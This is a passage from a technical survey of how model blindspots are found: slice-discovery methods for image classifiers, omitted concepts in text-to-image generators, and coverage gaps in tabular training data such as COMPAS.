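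$$\text{recall}(\Psi) = \frac{|\Psi \cap (C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_n)|}{|\Psi|}$$

Here $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the clusters that belong to the blindspot. The method has covered the blindspot if recall reaches a second threshold, $\lambda_r$, which is also 0.8.

Suppose a method returns two clusters for a blindspot of 200 images. The first has 80 images, 72 of them in the blindspot, and the second has 120, 100 of them in the blindspot. Their precisions are 0.90 and 0.83, which are high enough for both to count. Together they contain 172 of the 200 blindspot images, a recall of 0.86, so the method has covered the blindspot. Neither cluster would have been enough alone, because the first contains only 36% of the blindspot and the second 50%. Plumb and colleagues allow clusters to combine because someone who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras.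 If only 95 of the second cluster's images had been in the blindspot, its precision would have been 0.79, too low to count, and recall would have fallen to 0.36.

The *discovery rate* is the share of true blindspots that a method covers, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of its clusters that belong to no true blindspot. If the classifier in the example has a second blindspot that the method misses, the discovery rate is 0.5. If the method also returns a third cluster, of unrelated images, the false discovery rate is one third. Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of blindspots, which exists only for the synthetic pictures.

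### Which methods found the blindspots

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on two photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, planting blindspots such as "zebras" in a classifier that detects animals. Because the task was harder, they loosened the thresholds to 0.5 for both precision and recall on MS-COCO, and to 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for recall on OpenImages.

| Method | Shapes, discovery rate | Shapes, false discovery rate | MS-COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
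|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Even with the more lenient thresholds, the best method missed about half of the planted blindspots on MS-COCO. Part of the difference between Domino and Spotlight comes from the embedding. Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, and these look much more like the photographs in MS-COCO than like coloured squares. When Plumb and colleagues ran Domino with the classifier's own embedding instead, its discovery rate on the shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

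All four methods did worse when a classifier had more blindspots. A common failure was merging two blindspots into one cluster. Plumb and colleagues inspected the two-dimensional embedding in ten configurations where PlaneSpot had often done this. The blindspots were clearly separate in eight of them, so the clustering step was at fault there. Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding blindspots defined by more properties, which contain fewer images. All four were less likely to find a blindspot if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture.

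Discovery rates also depended heavily on the methods' settings. In the tuning runs, PlaneSpot's rate was 0.95 with a confidence weight of 0.025 and 0.57 with confidence left out. Spotlight's fell from 0.88 to 0.49 when the minimum weight was lowered from 1% to 0.5%. Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they knew the planted blindspots in 20 spare configurations, but a developer with an ordinary classifier has no comparable set to tune on.

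On MS-COCO, they first checked that each network had learned its planted blindspots, which required a gap in recall of at least 20 percentage points. In 25 of 90 configurations, the network had not learned them. Narrow blindspots such as "elephants with people" were harder to plant, particularly when there were several, so a plain comparison would have mixed the effects of number and narrowness. They therefore built separate sets of classifiers that varied only one of these, and found that having more blindspots and having narrower ones each still made discovery harder.

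The ranking of the methods is less certain. Yu and colleagues reran three of them on the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues had built, and PlaneSpot came last. For groups made rare in training, 18% of PlaneSpot's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted group, compared with 53% for Domino and 61% for Yu and colleagues' own method, which searches directly for groups that combine high loss with high compactness. According to Plumb and colleagues, each model in that benchmark has only one planted blindspot. Precision on the top ten images also does not measure whether a method finds the rest of the group. In all three comparisons, the testers' own method performed best.

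### Leaving a group out of training

Annotators seldom mislabel every image in a group, so Plumb and colleagues tried to plant blindspots in more natural ways, on 50 more configurations of shapes. They report the results in an appendix.

| What happened to the group in training | Configurations in which the network learned the blindspots |
|---|---|
| Every label was wrong | All |
| Each label was flipped with probability 0.5 | 36 of 50 |
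| Each label was flipped with probability 0.3 | 5 of 50 |
| The group was absent | 0 of 50 |

A noise rate of 0.3 seldom worked, probably because seven labels in ten were still right, so the right answer remained the best guess for the group. At 0.5, the labels within the group carry no information, but the networks still failed to learn all the intended blindspots in 14 configurations, presumably because they generalized from the correctly labelled pictures outside the group.

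Removing a group of images from the training data failed to cause a blindspot in all 50 attempts. The networks had no training examples of, for instance, orange striped squares on speckled backgrounds with text, yet their recall on such pictures was not significantly worse than elsewhere. This was a nuisance for Plumb and colleagues, who wanted blindspots to study, but it is the clearest negative result in this literature on the relation between data gaps and blindspots.

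The design of the pictures explains much of it. If each property has two equally likely values, a group defined by five of them makes up about one picture in 32. Nearly every feature of the missing pictures also appears in the others. For example, the training data still contain orange striped squares on speckled backgrounds without text, and the same squares with text on plain backgrounds. The gap is small and surrounded by similar pictures, like the patch in the middle of the cat's body in the experiment that Shahbazi and colleagues describe. The networks had also trained on other images beforehand, so they did not have to learn about edges and colours from the shapes alone.

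Only the presence of a square predicts the label across all the remaining pictures, and a network that learns this rule will also get the missing group right. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs, by contrast, the gap let a wrong rule based on colour fit the training data just as well as the right one. The number of missing examples may matter less than whether the remaining ones exclude the wrong rules.

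Plumb and colleagues removed only narrow combinations, and they don't report what happens to a network that has never seen a striped square of any kind. A striped square also isn't much like a photograph, since a cat seen from behind doesn't consist of a few parts that all appear separately in pictures of other cats. The 50 failures show that a network can generalise despite this kind of gap in its training data, but they don't show how often it will do so with real data.

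### Blindspots with and without gaps in real data

Wider gaps in the training data can do damage. D'Eon and colleagues also ran Spotlight on a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first group it found consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The model had learned the task only from English sentences. Spanish reviews share little vocabulary with English ones, and the way the model splits text into pieces also seemed to suit Spanish badly.

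Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 test settings in which blindspots had one of three causes, which were rarity, correlation and wrong labels. In the rarity settings, a subclass made up only 1–10% of its class in the training set. In the correlation settings, two features tended to occur together, for example birds and sky, so a classifier might rely on the sky to recognize birds. In the third kind, up to 30% of the group had wrong labels. They trained a classifier on each dataset and kept it only if its accuracy on the affected group was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. Some classifiers trained with rare groups met this criterion, so scarcity can produce blindspots in photographs. But because they discarded the classifiers that didn't meet it, the benchmark doesn't show how often scarcity has this effect.

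The same experiments suggest that the cause of a blindspot affects how easy it is to find. With trained classifiers on natural images, using CLIP's embedding instead of the classifier's own raised precision by nearly 15 percentage points overall, but by much less on the correlation groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues reason that a classifier that relies on the sky has to represent the sky, so its embedding separates pictures with and without it. A classifier that has seen few examples of a rare group doesn't have to represent what distinguishes that group. This also casts some doubt on SpotCheck's results, because a network must represent exactly the properties that define a group of shapes to mislabel that group every time. Planted blindspots may therefore be unusually easy to find in the network's embedding. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural blindspots behave differently.

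Singla and colleagues found the opposite kind of blindspot, one with no obvious gap in the training data. They ran Barlow on photographs that a standard classifier had trained on, which gave them about 1,300 images per class instead of 50. The classifier missed 31% of all purses, but 42% of those that only weakly activated a feature that seems to respond to buckles. This group accounted for 64% of the missed purses. Together, these figures imply that the group contained roughly 600 of the 1,300 photographs, so the classifier had plenty of purses without a visible buckle to learn from. The buckle description is an interpretation, however, based on people looking at what activates the feature. Singla and colleagues suggest masking the buckles in training so that the network has to use the rest of the purse.

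### Whether people can use the groups

A cluster of images is of little use until somebody describes it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), by the same four researchers who built SpotCheck, tested this step separately. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs from MS-COCO. The classifier had been trained normally, with no planted blindspots. For each group, three students wrote down what kind of image they thought the classifier failed on. Some groups came from Domino, some came from PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of misclassified images. The students didn't know which was which.

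The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
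| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. The two methods ranked in the opposite order in Plumb and colleagues' tests.

Students found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions of these groups matched more of the images, about 13 of 20 compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that matched more images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods favor errors. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the zebras photographed next to people. If a method returns only the missed 10%, the user sees a coherent group with an accuracy of zero and wrongly concludes that the classifier can't detect zebras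 next to people.

The three students also disagreed about what they saw. They gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, the three descriptions were all different.

New images can correct a description of a blindspot that is too broad. Earlier researchers had reported that an ImageNet classifier recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands of the angler holding it, which suggested a blindspot for tench that nobody is holding. Plumb and colleagues suspected a different blindspot after looking at their two-dimensional map of the tench photographs. They collected 40 new pictures each of tench in people's hands, in nets and under water. The classifier recognised all 40 tench in hands, 39 in nets and 35 under water. The samples are small, but the result for nets casts doubt on the broader description.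 A developer who relied on that description might have collected unnecessary photographs of tench in nets.

### Newer methods

Some newer methods are meant to give the user better evidence about why a group fails. *VISLIX* (2025) extends slice discovery to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. It combines an embedding of the detected object with one of its surroundings. In one case, the wider view showed that some barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which had probably caused the error. VISLIX also adds nearby correct detections to each group before calculating precision and recall. This should reduce the problem with the zebras, because the user sees successes as well as failures.

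Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to explanations from an outside model such as CLIP, because that model plays no part in the classifier's decisions and has its own biases. They work with *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that first estimate whether each concept on a fixed list is present and then choose a label from those estimates alone. For example, a skin classifier might first estimate whether a lesion is asymmetric and then use that estimate to decide whether to label it melanoma.

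This structure allows a direct test of what causes an error. CB-SLICE switches one concept at a time on or off for each misclassified image and measures how much the predicted label shifts. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect, clusters the errors by the classifier's estimates of those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images it contains. To save the user time, it ranks clusters higher if their members receive the same wrong label and lie close together. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods.

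CB-SLICE applies only to classifiers built in this way, and it can't name a cause that is missing from the list of concepts. If the list for road signs has no entry for snow, CB-SLICE will have to describe a snow-related cluster using other concepts. It also clusters only misclassified images, so the classifier's accuracy on every cluster is zero. A developer would still have to collect images that fit the description, including ones the classifier gets right, and measure its accuracy on them.

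## Image generators that leave out concepts they were trained on

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a caption. Most generators in this section are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the caption. Plumb and colleagues defined a classifier's blindspots by its relative performance, which they measured by counting errors. A caption has no single right picture, so a tester can check what a generator's pictures contain instead. If bird feeders are common in a set of real photographs, but a generator given the photographs' captions hardly ever draws one, it is leaving them out.

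Bohacek and colleagues based their definition of a *conceptual blindspot* on this comparison. The concept has to be present in the training data, so a generator that can't draw a bird feeder because it never trained on a picture of one has only a data gap. The accompanying measurements separate blindspots from data gaps less well than the definition does.

### Concepts, energy and two thresholds

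Bohacek and colleagues first describe how real images come about. Nature, so to speak, picks a list of concepts $c$, such as "palm tree" or "dusk", with probability

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_k E(c_k)\Big)$$

and a function $G$ turns the list into an image. $E(c_k)$ is the *energy* of concept $k$, a term from physics, where states with low energy are the most probable. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that $G$ can be inverted, so that an image determines its concepts.

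Because the energies are added, the probability of a list is a product with one factor per concept, which treats the concepts as independent. Under this assumption, a palm tree is as likely to appear next to a glacier as on a beach. The assumption is false, but it lets a tester examine one concept at a time.

The second definition compares real and generated images. Let $\xi_k(x)$ be the strength with which concept $k$ is active in image $x$. The *energy difference* for the concept is

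$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{mean of } \xi_k \text{ in generated images} - \text{mean of } \xi_k \text{ in real images}\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A concept that is equally active in both sets of images scores 0.5.

The third definition sets the thresholds. A concept is *suppressed* if $\delta(k)$ is below 0.1 and *exaggerated* if it is above 0.9.

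Suppose the activation for "bird feeder" averages 3.0 in real images and 0.8 in generated ones. The difference is −2.2, and $\sigma(-2.2)$ is almost exactly 0.1, so the concept is right at the threshold. In general, a score of 0.1 means that the mean activation is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, lower in generated images. If the generated mean were 1.9, the difference would be −1.1 and the score 0.25. Bohacek and colleagues mention traffic signs as a concept at roughly this level, where the generators do poorly but don't fail completely.

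Whether a concept counts as a blindspot therefore depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were twice as large, a difference of −1.1 would become −2.2, and a score of 0.25 would become 0.1, even though the pictures would be the same. Bohacek and colleagues prove that $\delta$ puts concepts in the same order as the plain difference in means, so doubling the activations wouldn't change the order, though it would change how many concepts count as blindspots. That number also depends on a setting called the temperature, which was 0.8 in their main analysis. If they divided the difference by the temperature, as is usual, a drop of about 1.8 was enough for a concept to count as suppressed.

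Scale matters most for uncommon concepts. Activations can't be negative, so the mean in the generated images can't fall below zero. If bird feeders appear in 1% of real images, with an activation of 10 each time, the real mean is 0.1, and a generator that never draws a bird feeder scores 0.475, which looks nearly perfect. The formula can detect such an omission only if the activations are rescaled first. Bohacek and colleagues mention a normalization step in their appendix that may rescale them.

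There is also a problem with signs. They give a second expression for $\delta$, as a ratio of the concept's probabilities in the two sets:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{p_k(\text{generated})}{p_k(\text{real}) + p_k(\text{generated})}$$

Under the usual interpretation of energy, a higher value makes a concept less probable, so $p_k$ is proportional to $e^{-\xi_k}$. The bird feeder with means of 3.0 and 0.8 would then score $e^{-0.8}/(e^{-3.0}+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.9, and count as exaggerated instead of suppressed. The two expressions agree only if a higher value makes the concept more probable. The activations in this method indicate that a concept is present, so the first expression is the one to use. The paper's proof about the order of the concepts also uses it, although a second proof, about sampling error, subtracts the means in the opposite order.

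### From captions to concept scores

Bohacek and colleagues sampled 10,000 image–caption pairs from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images and their accompanying text. The original release is no longer available because it contained child sexual abuse material and other unsafe images, so they used a filtered replacement. They kept only pairs whose image was still online. Each generator then generated an image from each caption alone, at its default settings.

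DINOv2 turned each picture into 261 lists of numbers, most of which describe a small patch of the picture. The sparse autoencoder rewrote each list using at most five of its 32,000 concepts. Real and generated images went through the same steps, so the researchers could compare the activation of every concept across the two sets. (Bohacek later led a similar study of language models.)

The comparison is only useful if the dictionary is stable, so Bohacek and colleagues chose the variant that Fel, Lubana and colleagues presented in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). An ordinary decoder can learn any vectors that help rebuild the embeddings, including ones far from the embedding of any image. A "bird feeder" entry might then exist after one training run but not the next, and the blindspot would appear or disappear with it.

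The archetypal variant allows only weighted averages of real embeddings. If the rows of $A$ are those embeddings, the dictionary has to be

$$D = WA$$

where the numbers in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Averages always lie among the points they come from, which leaves much less room for a dictionary to drift.

In this case the real data were the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. LAION also contains advertisements, scanned forms and screenshots, and if ImageNet has nothing similar, no average of its images will represent them well. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design of a sparse autoencoder also limits which concepts it can detect, because each design builds in an assumption about how a network encodes concepts.

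Bohacek and colleagues named the interesting dictionary entries themselves, but also tried using GPT-4o for this. When they gave it a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heat map over the wood, it described the ring, and longer explanations of the heat map didn't help. It recognised the wood texture only after they hid the rest of the picture.

### What four generators omitted and overdid

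The four generators tested were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four had concepts at both extremes of the scores, but the low tail was longer and denser. The table gives the skewness, which is negative when the longer tail is on the low side, and the correlation of each generator's 32,000 scores with those of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Generator | Skewness | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
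|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

All four generators suppressed the plain white areas of documents, even when the caption called for them. Only Kandinsky left out pans. The generators also exaggerated some concepts, including palm trees, wooden backgrounds, and dark shadows under animals. Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one generator exaggerated and found no clear example.

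Much of what a generator leaves out seems to depend on the generator, because generators trained on similar data can have different blindspots. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kandinsky have a correlation of 0.46, so one set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Even this may overstate what they have in common, because all the scores use the same real images. If that sample happened to contain unusually many bird feeders, every generator would seem to suppress them. The two versions of Stable Diffusion do have similar blindspots, but they also share most of their design. Differences in the exact data each generator was trained on could also explain part of the difference in blindspots.

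A follow-up test supports this for two concepts. For each suppressed concept, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 50 prompts, generated five images from each prompt, had the autoencoder rank the results, and then looked through all of them. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, at best producing a string or a holder, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could draw glossy DVDs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the round hole and rarely the disc. This is better evidence of a blindspot than the score alone, because every prompt asked for the concept. In the main analysis, a photograph captioned "modern kitchen" may contain a pan that the caption doesn't mention, so a generator that follows the caption but leaves out the pan still gets a lower score for pans.

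A good score can also be misleading. The researchers found repeated templates, such as the same outline of a piece of clothing, in the pairs of real and generated images that differed least. The generator had apparently copied a common training image. Some of the largest differences came from vague or wrong captions, while others came from the generator failing to draw something the caption clearly described.

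The scores for single concepts also don't show errors in how concepts combine. For example, a generator could draw palm trees and glaciers each at the right rate but wrongly put them in the same pictures. In an appendix, Bohacek and colleagues counted which pairs of concepts were active together. The generated images had about as many of these pairs as the real images, but a substantial share of them did not occur in the real images.

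Extra training after the main run reduced the differences. The researchers compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a generator more likely to produce the kind of picture people preferred when shown two side by side. For each pair of images, they measured the distance between the two lists of concept activations. The DPO version had a lower median distance and a narrower spread.

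Preference training may not bring omitted concepts back in general. The comparison covers only one generator, and the average distance can fall even if a few concepts get worse. Some concepts also tend to be unpopular. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models, which estimate how much people will like a picture, give low scores to deliberately ugly images, even when the user asked for them. One such model scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* below typical AI clip art. A generator trained to raise that model's scores could learn to avoid this kind of picture, however many examples its training data held.

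### How rare is too rare?

Bohacek and colleagues also asked whether scarcity causes the blindspots. For each concept, they counted how many of the real images activated it and plotted this count against the size of the energy difference. Rare concepts often had large differences, especially suppressed ones, while common concepts tended to have small differences. They concluded that many blindspots come from the long tail of the data, the many concepts that each occur only a few times.

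Chance probably explains part of the pattern. If a concept is active in five of the real images, even a perfectly faithful generator might easily produce it two or nine times, so a large relative difference would mean nothing. But chance would make some rare concepts appear too often and others too seldom, so it doesn't obviously explain why they were so often suppressed.

The result makes the difference between a conceptual blindspot and a data gap a matter of degree. The definition of a conceptual blindspot requires only that the concept be present in the training data, so a generator that can't draw a concept with three pictures among billions has a blindspot. It also has a data gap, because three pictures are too few. If the generator's pictures improve steadily as the number of examples grows, no particular number separates a data gap from a failure of the generator itself.

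Other measurements suggest that the improvement is in fact gradual. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares the frequency of concepts in training data with the performance of models that had learned from it, including text-to-image generators. The relation was roughly

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples of the concept. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 thus brings about as much improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The same relation appeared when the experimenters controlled for how similar the test and training sets were, and when they used an entirely synthetic training set. The results for generators are the weakest part for the present purpose, because they measure how attractive the pictures are, and a picture can be attractive without containing the concept.

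*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the *imitation threshold* as the smallest number of training images of a concept, such as a celebrity's face or Van Gogh's style, that a generator needs to produce recognisable pictures of it. Training even one generator is extremely expensive, so instead of training many on different numbers of images, the paper compares many concepts within one trained generator. It counts the training images of each concept and scores the generator's pictures of that concept. The celebrities it uses as examples have between 3 and about 90,000 training images each.

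With such a threshold, a tester could call failures below it data gaps and failures above it blindspots. The threshold can exist even if the pictures improve gradually, since they will at some point become good enough to recognise, but where it falls depends on how strict the judge is. The comparison also assumes that a face with many training images would be no easier to imitate than a face with few if the numbers were equal. A sensible test for bird feeders would be to check how well the generator draws other concepts with a similar number of training images. If it draws most of them well, scarcity is a poor explanation for its failure to draw bird feeders.

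Bohacek and colleagues start by mentioning failures that are harder to blame on scarce training data. Image generators of this period were known for drawing malformed hands, even though hands must be among the most common things in photographs. They were also known for drawing the wrong number of objects when asked for four.

### Was the concept in the training data?

Bohacek and colleagues inferred that the generators had trained on a concept, such as bird feeders, because it occurred in their sample from LAION. They did not look up how many pictures of it each generator had trained on. The four generators had trained on LAION-5B or material derived from it, and some had also trained on other data. A concept in the sample can therefore be missing from the portion that a particular generator used.

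The opposite error is more likely for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one LAION image in 100,000. The whole collection then holds about 50,000 pictures of it, but a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If the sample contains none, this method can't detect a generator's inability to draw the concept. Bohacek and colleagues prove that 10,000 pairs are enough to estimate an average activation closely, but acknowledge that the sample may not cover the long tail of rare concepts.

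Even when a concept is common in the training images, the captions may rarely name it. People who post a scanned form online seldom mention that the paper is white. A generator learns what "white" or "bird feeder" refers to from captions that include the words. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) isolates this effect with small generators and controlled training sets. The images vary in four properties, two for each of two objects, and the experimenters left some of these out of the captions. When the captions specified fewer than two properties, average accuracy on the full combination fell below 0.30. The generators usually got the captioned properties right and the others wrong. Adjusting the generator's internal representation of the prompt, rather than its wording, helped somewhat, but accuracy still fell quickly as the captions became less complete.

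How common a concept is depends on whether one counts it in captions or in images. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) counts single words and pairs of words in LAION's captions, so it misses every bird feeder that appears in an image but not in its caption. The autoencoder counts what is visible, so it would include them. For a generator that works from text, the useful number is probably how many images show the concept and also have captions that name it, which neither count provides.

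The autoencoder can also fail to detect concepts correctly. It may have no entry for a concept, or its entry may respond to something else in the same pictures. For example, a "bird feeder" entry that mostly responds to the hanging string would give misleading scores for both the real and the generated images.

The section that introduces the paper's main scores is titled "Generative Image Models Cannot Produce Unseen Concepts", but it doesn't test that claim. It reports scores for the 32,000 dictionary entries, which the researchers otherwise treat as present in the training data, and includes no concept known to be missing from it. To test the claim, they would have to remove every picture of some concept from the training data, train a generator on the rest, and prompt it for the concept, much as Plumb and colleagues did with their classifiers.

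A generator can also fail to draw a concept that it has, in some sense, learned. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes an intervention for Stable Diffusion 3.0 and two versions of FLUX, a generator from Black Forest Labs. Human judges and GPT-4o both rated the pictures better with the intervention in every category of RareBench, a test made up of unusual requests. The generators had apparently already learned the information they needed, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. If that is also true of bird feeders in Kandinsky, there may be a less expensive fix than adding more pictures of bird feeders to the training data. But the experiment used different generators and different concepts, and Bohacek and colleagues say that their own attempts to steer the generators towards suppressed concepts did not work.

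### Newer generators

The four generators date from 2022 and 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on newer ones. The closest work is Tang, Lagzian and colleagues' *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025). They also used sparse networks to break images down into visual patterns, each described in words, and kept 5,309 of them. Human annotators agreed that a description matched the image 93% of the time. The team then evaluated eight generators, including DALL·E 3, FLUX, Kolors and several versions of SDXL, a successor to the early Stable Diffusion models.

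Tang and colleagues measured how well a picture fits its prompt by counting the patterns that were active for only one of the two. By this measure, pictures from recent generators often fit their prompts better than real photographs fit their captions, and Tang and colleagues consider the problem largely solved. But the generated pictures were less varied in content than natural images. Both results could have the same cause. A photograph of a kitchen contains many things its caption doesn't mention, so a generator that draws only what the caption names will produce pictures that fit the text better but contain less.

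Like Bohacek and colleagues, they found that generators are alike in some ways and different in others. The eight represented meaning similarly but had different characteristic failures. Their method takes its patterns from AI-generated images, which gives it a limitation that the earlier method lacks. If no generator draws the white of a document properly, that concept may never enter the list, and nobody will notice that it is missing. Bohacek and colleagues took their dictionary from photographs, so they could find a concept that all four generators suppressed.

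Tests of specific abilities show that some old failures persist. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses a model that can read images to judge pictures from five generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. FLUX succeeded on 65.5% of prompts for one object, 10.3% for two and 3.4% for three. It wrote phrases of three tokens (short pieces of text) correctly 84% of the time, ten tokens 40% of the time, and fifty tokens never. Pairs of objects and passages of text are common on the web, so a shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain these results, though the test did not include a count of the training data.

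Unusual combinations also remain difficult. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of "a toad cheerleading". *RADIANCE* (2026) reports that newer designs such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX still have trouble with rare or complicated requests, and attributes this to web data that over-represent common patterns. "Rare" means something different here than it does for Bohacek and colleagues, because toads and cheerleaders are both easy to find and only the combination is scarce. Plumb and colleagues' classifiers handled combinations absent from their training data, but they only had to detect a square, whatever else was in the picture, while a generator has to produce every part of the combination and fit the parts together.

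An image generator can leave out a familiar concept because of other words in the prompt. *Dominating vs. Dominated* (2025) gives the example of "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which a generator drew the castle but no coaster, whatever the random seed. A single score for "coaster", averaged over thousands of captions, would hide this failure, because the coaster may be missing only when the prompt also includes something with a very distinctive appearance.

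Two recent methods look for omissions without a sample of the training data. *MineTheGap* (2025) writes variations of a prompt and then checks which of them never appear in the generated images. For "A photo of a doctor", a fast version of FLUX produced no women, while three other generators each produced at least one. The method compares the images with the written variations, so it needs no information about how many female doctors were in the training data. The result doesn't show that the generator would fail to draw a female doctor if the prompt asked for one.

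*RAIGen* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the generator's own activations instead of those of an outside network such as DINOv2. It collects 5,000 images for each prompt, such as "A photo of a" followed by a profession, and looks for meaningful concepts that are active in only a few of them. The generator can draw these concepts but seldom does. A concept that it never draws leaves no activations in those images, so this search would probably miss a bird feeder in Kandinsky, and finding that gap would still require a comparison with real photographs.

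## Records, skin images and sensors: finding gaps by examining the data

Bohacek and colleagues had to infer from a sample of web images whether a generator had trained on pictures of bird feeders. Someone who has the training data can count such examples directly, before training a model. In a table of records, each column is a property to count. Photographs and sensor readings are harder to count because a person or a network first has to group them.

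### Patterns in a table of records

Counting one column at a time can miss a gap. A dataset may contain plenty of widowed people and plenty of Hispanic people but almost no widowed Hispanic people. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes such combinations with *patterns*. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. Its coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold $\tau$.

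One uncovered pattern brings many others with it. A hospital with too few records of patients over 65 also has too few of smokers over 65, of diabetics over 65, and so on. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only the *maximal uncovered patterns*, which give the broadest description of each gap. A pattern $P$ is one of these if

$$cov(P) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad cov(P') \geq \tau \ \text{ for every } P' \text{ made by opening one of } P\text{'s fixed values}$$

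The five records below come from an example of theirs, with invented names for the columns.

| Patient | Over 65 | Diabetic | Smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes |

Each of the three attributes can be "yes", "no" or open, which gives 27 patterns. At a threshold of 1, nine patterns are uncovered, from "over 65" down to "over 65, diabetic, smoker", but only "over 65" is maximal. At a threshold of 2, there are three more maximal patterns: diabetic smokers, diabetic nonsmokers, and nonsmokers without diabetes. Each matches only one patient, while the broader groups that contain them (diabetics, nonsmokers and so on) all have at least two.

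Asudeh and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people that the newsroom ProPublica published while investigating racial bias in programs that predict re-offending. Two sexes, four age groups, four racial categories and seven marital statuses give 600 patterns. Each value on its own passed a threshold of 10 records, but 65 maximal uncovered patterns remained, 19 of which specified only two values. One of those 19 was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had two records for them, both of people who had offended several times.

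The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of attributes. Thirteen yes/no attributes of Airbnb listings give about 1.6 million patterns, and a sample of 1,000 listings had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50. Only one of those fixed a single value, and fewer than forty fixed two. The paper's fastest search uses the fact that narrowing a pattern never increases the number of records it matches. The search fixes values one at a time until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then unfixes values until every broader pattern is covered. It can then skip all patterns broader or narrower than the one it found, since none of them can be maximal.

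One new record can help to fill several gaps, so the paper also looks for the fewest kinds of record that would cover them all. An expert first rules out combinations that are impossible or of no interest. For COMPAS, Asudeh and colleagues excluded people of unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single. The algorithm then picked the kind of person who would match the most remaining gaps, and repeated this until every two-value gap had a match. This produced five kinds of people, such as widowed Hispanics between 20 and 40. The developer would still need several people of each kind. For example, the data contains two widowed Hispanics, so it would take eight more to reach the threshold.

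### What the missing records did to a classifier

Asudeh and colleagues also tested whether a gap of this sort harms a model. They trained a decision tree to predict re-offending from sex, age, race and marital status, and derived the re-offending label from each person's number of prior offences. The tree's accuracy on a random test set was 76%. They set aside 20 of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women for testing and included 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the rest in the training data.

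When the training data included no Hispanic women, the model's accuracy on them was below 50%, worse than chance. It improved as the experimenters added Hispanic women's records, and the gains slowed at around 40 records, which they take as support for the usual rule of thumb of about 30. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout. However, the test group is so small that one woman changes its accuracy by five percentage points, and the data can't really distinguish a threshold of 40 from one of 25 or 60.

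A tree trained without women of "other races" was correct for 39% of them, while one trained without men of "other races" was correct for 59% of those men. Asudeh and colleagues infer that the men resembled the remaining records more closely than the women did. But one group may be harder to predict even with full data, which could explain some of the difference.

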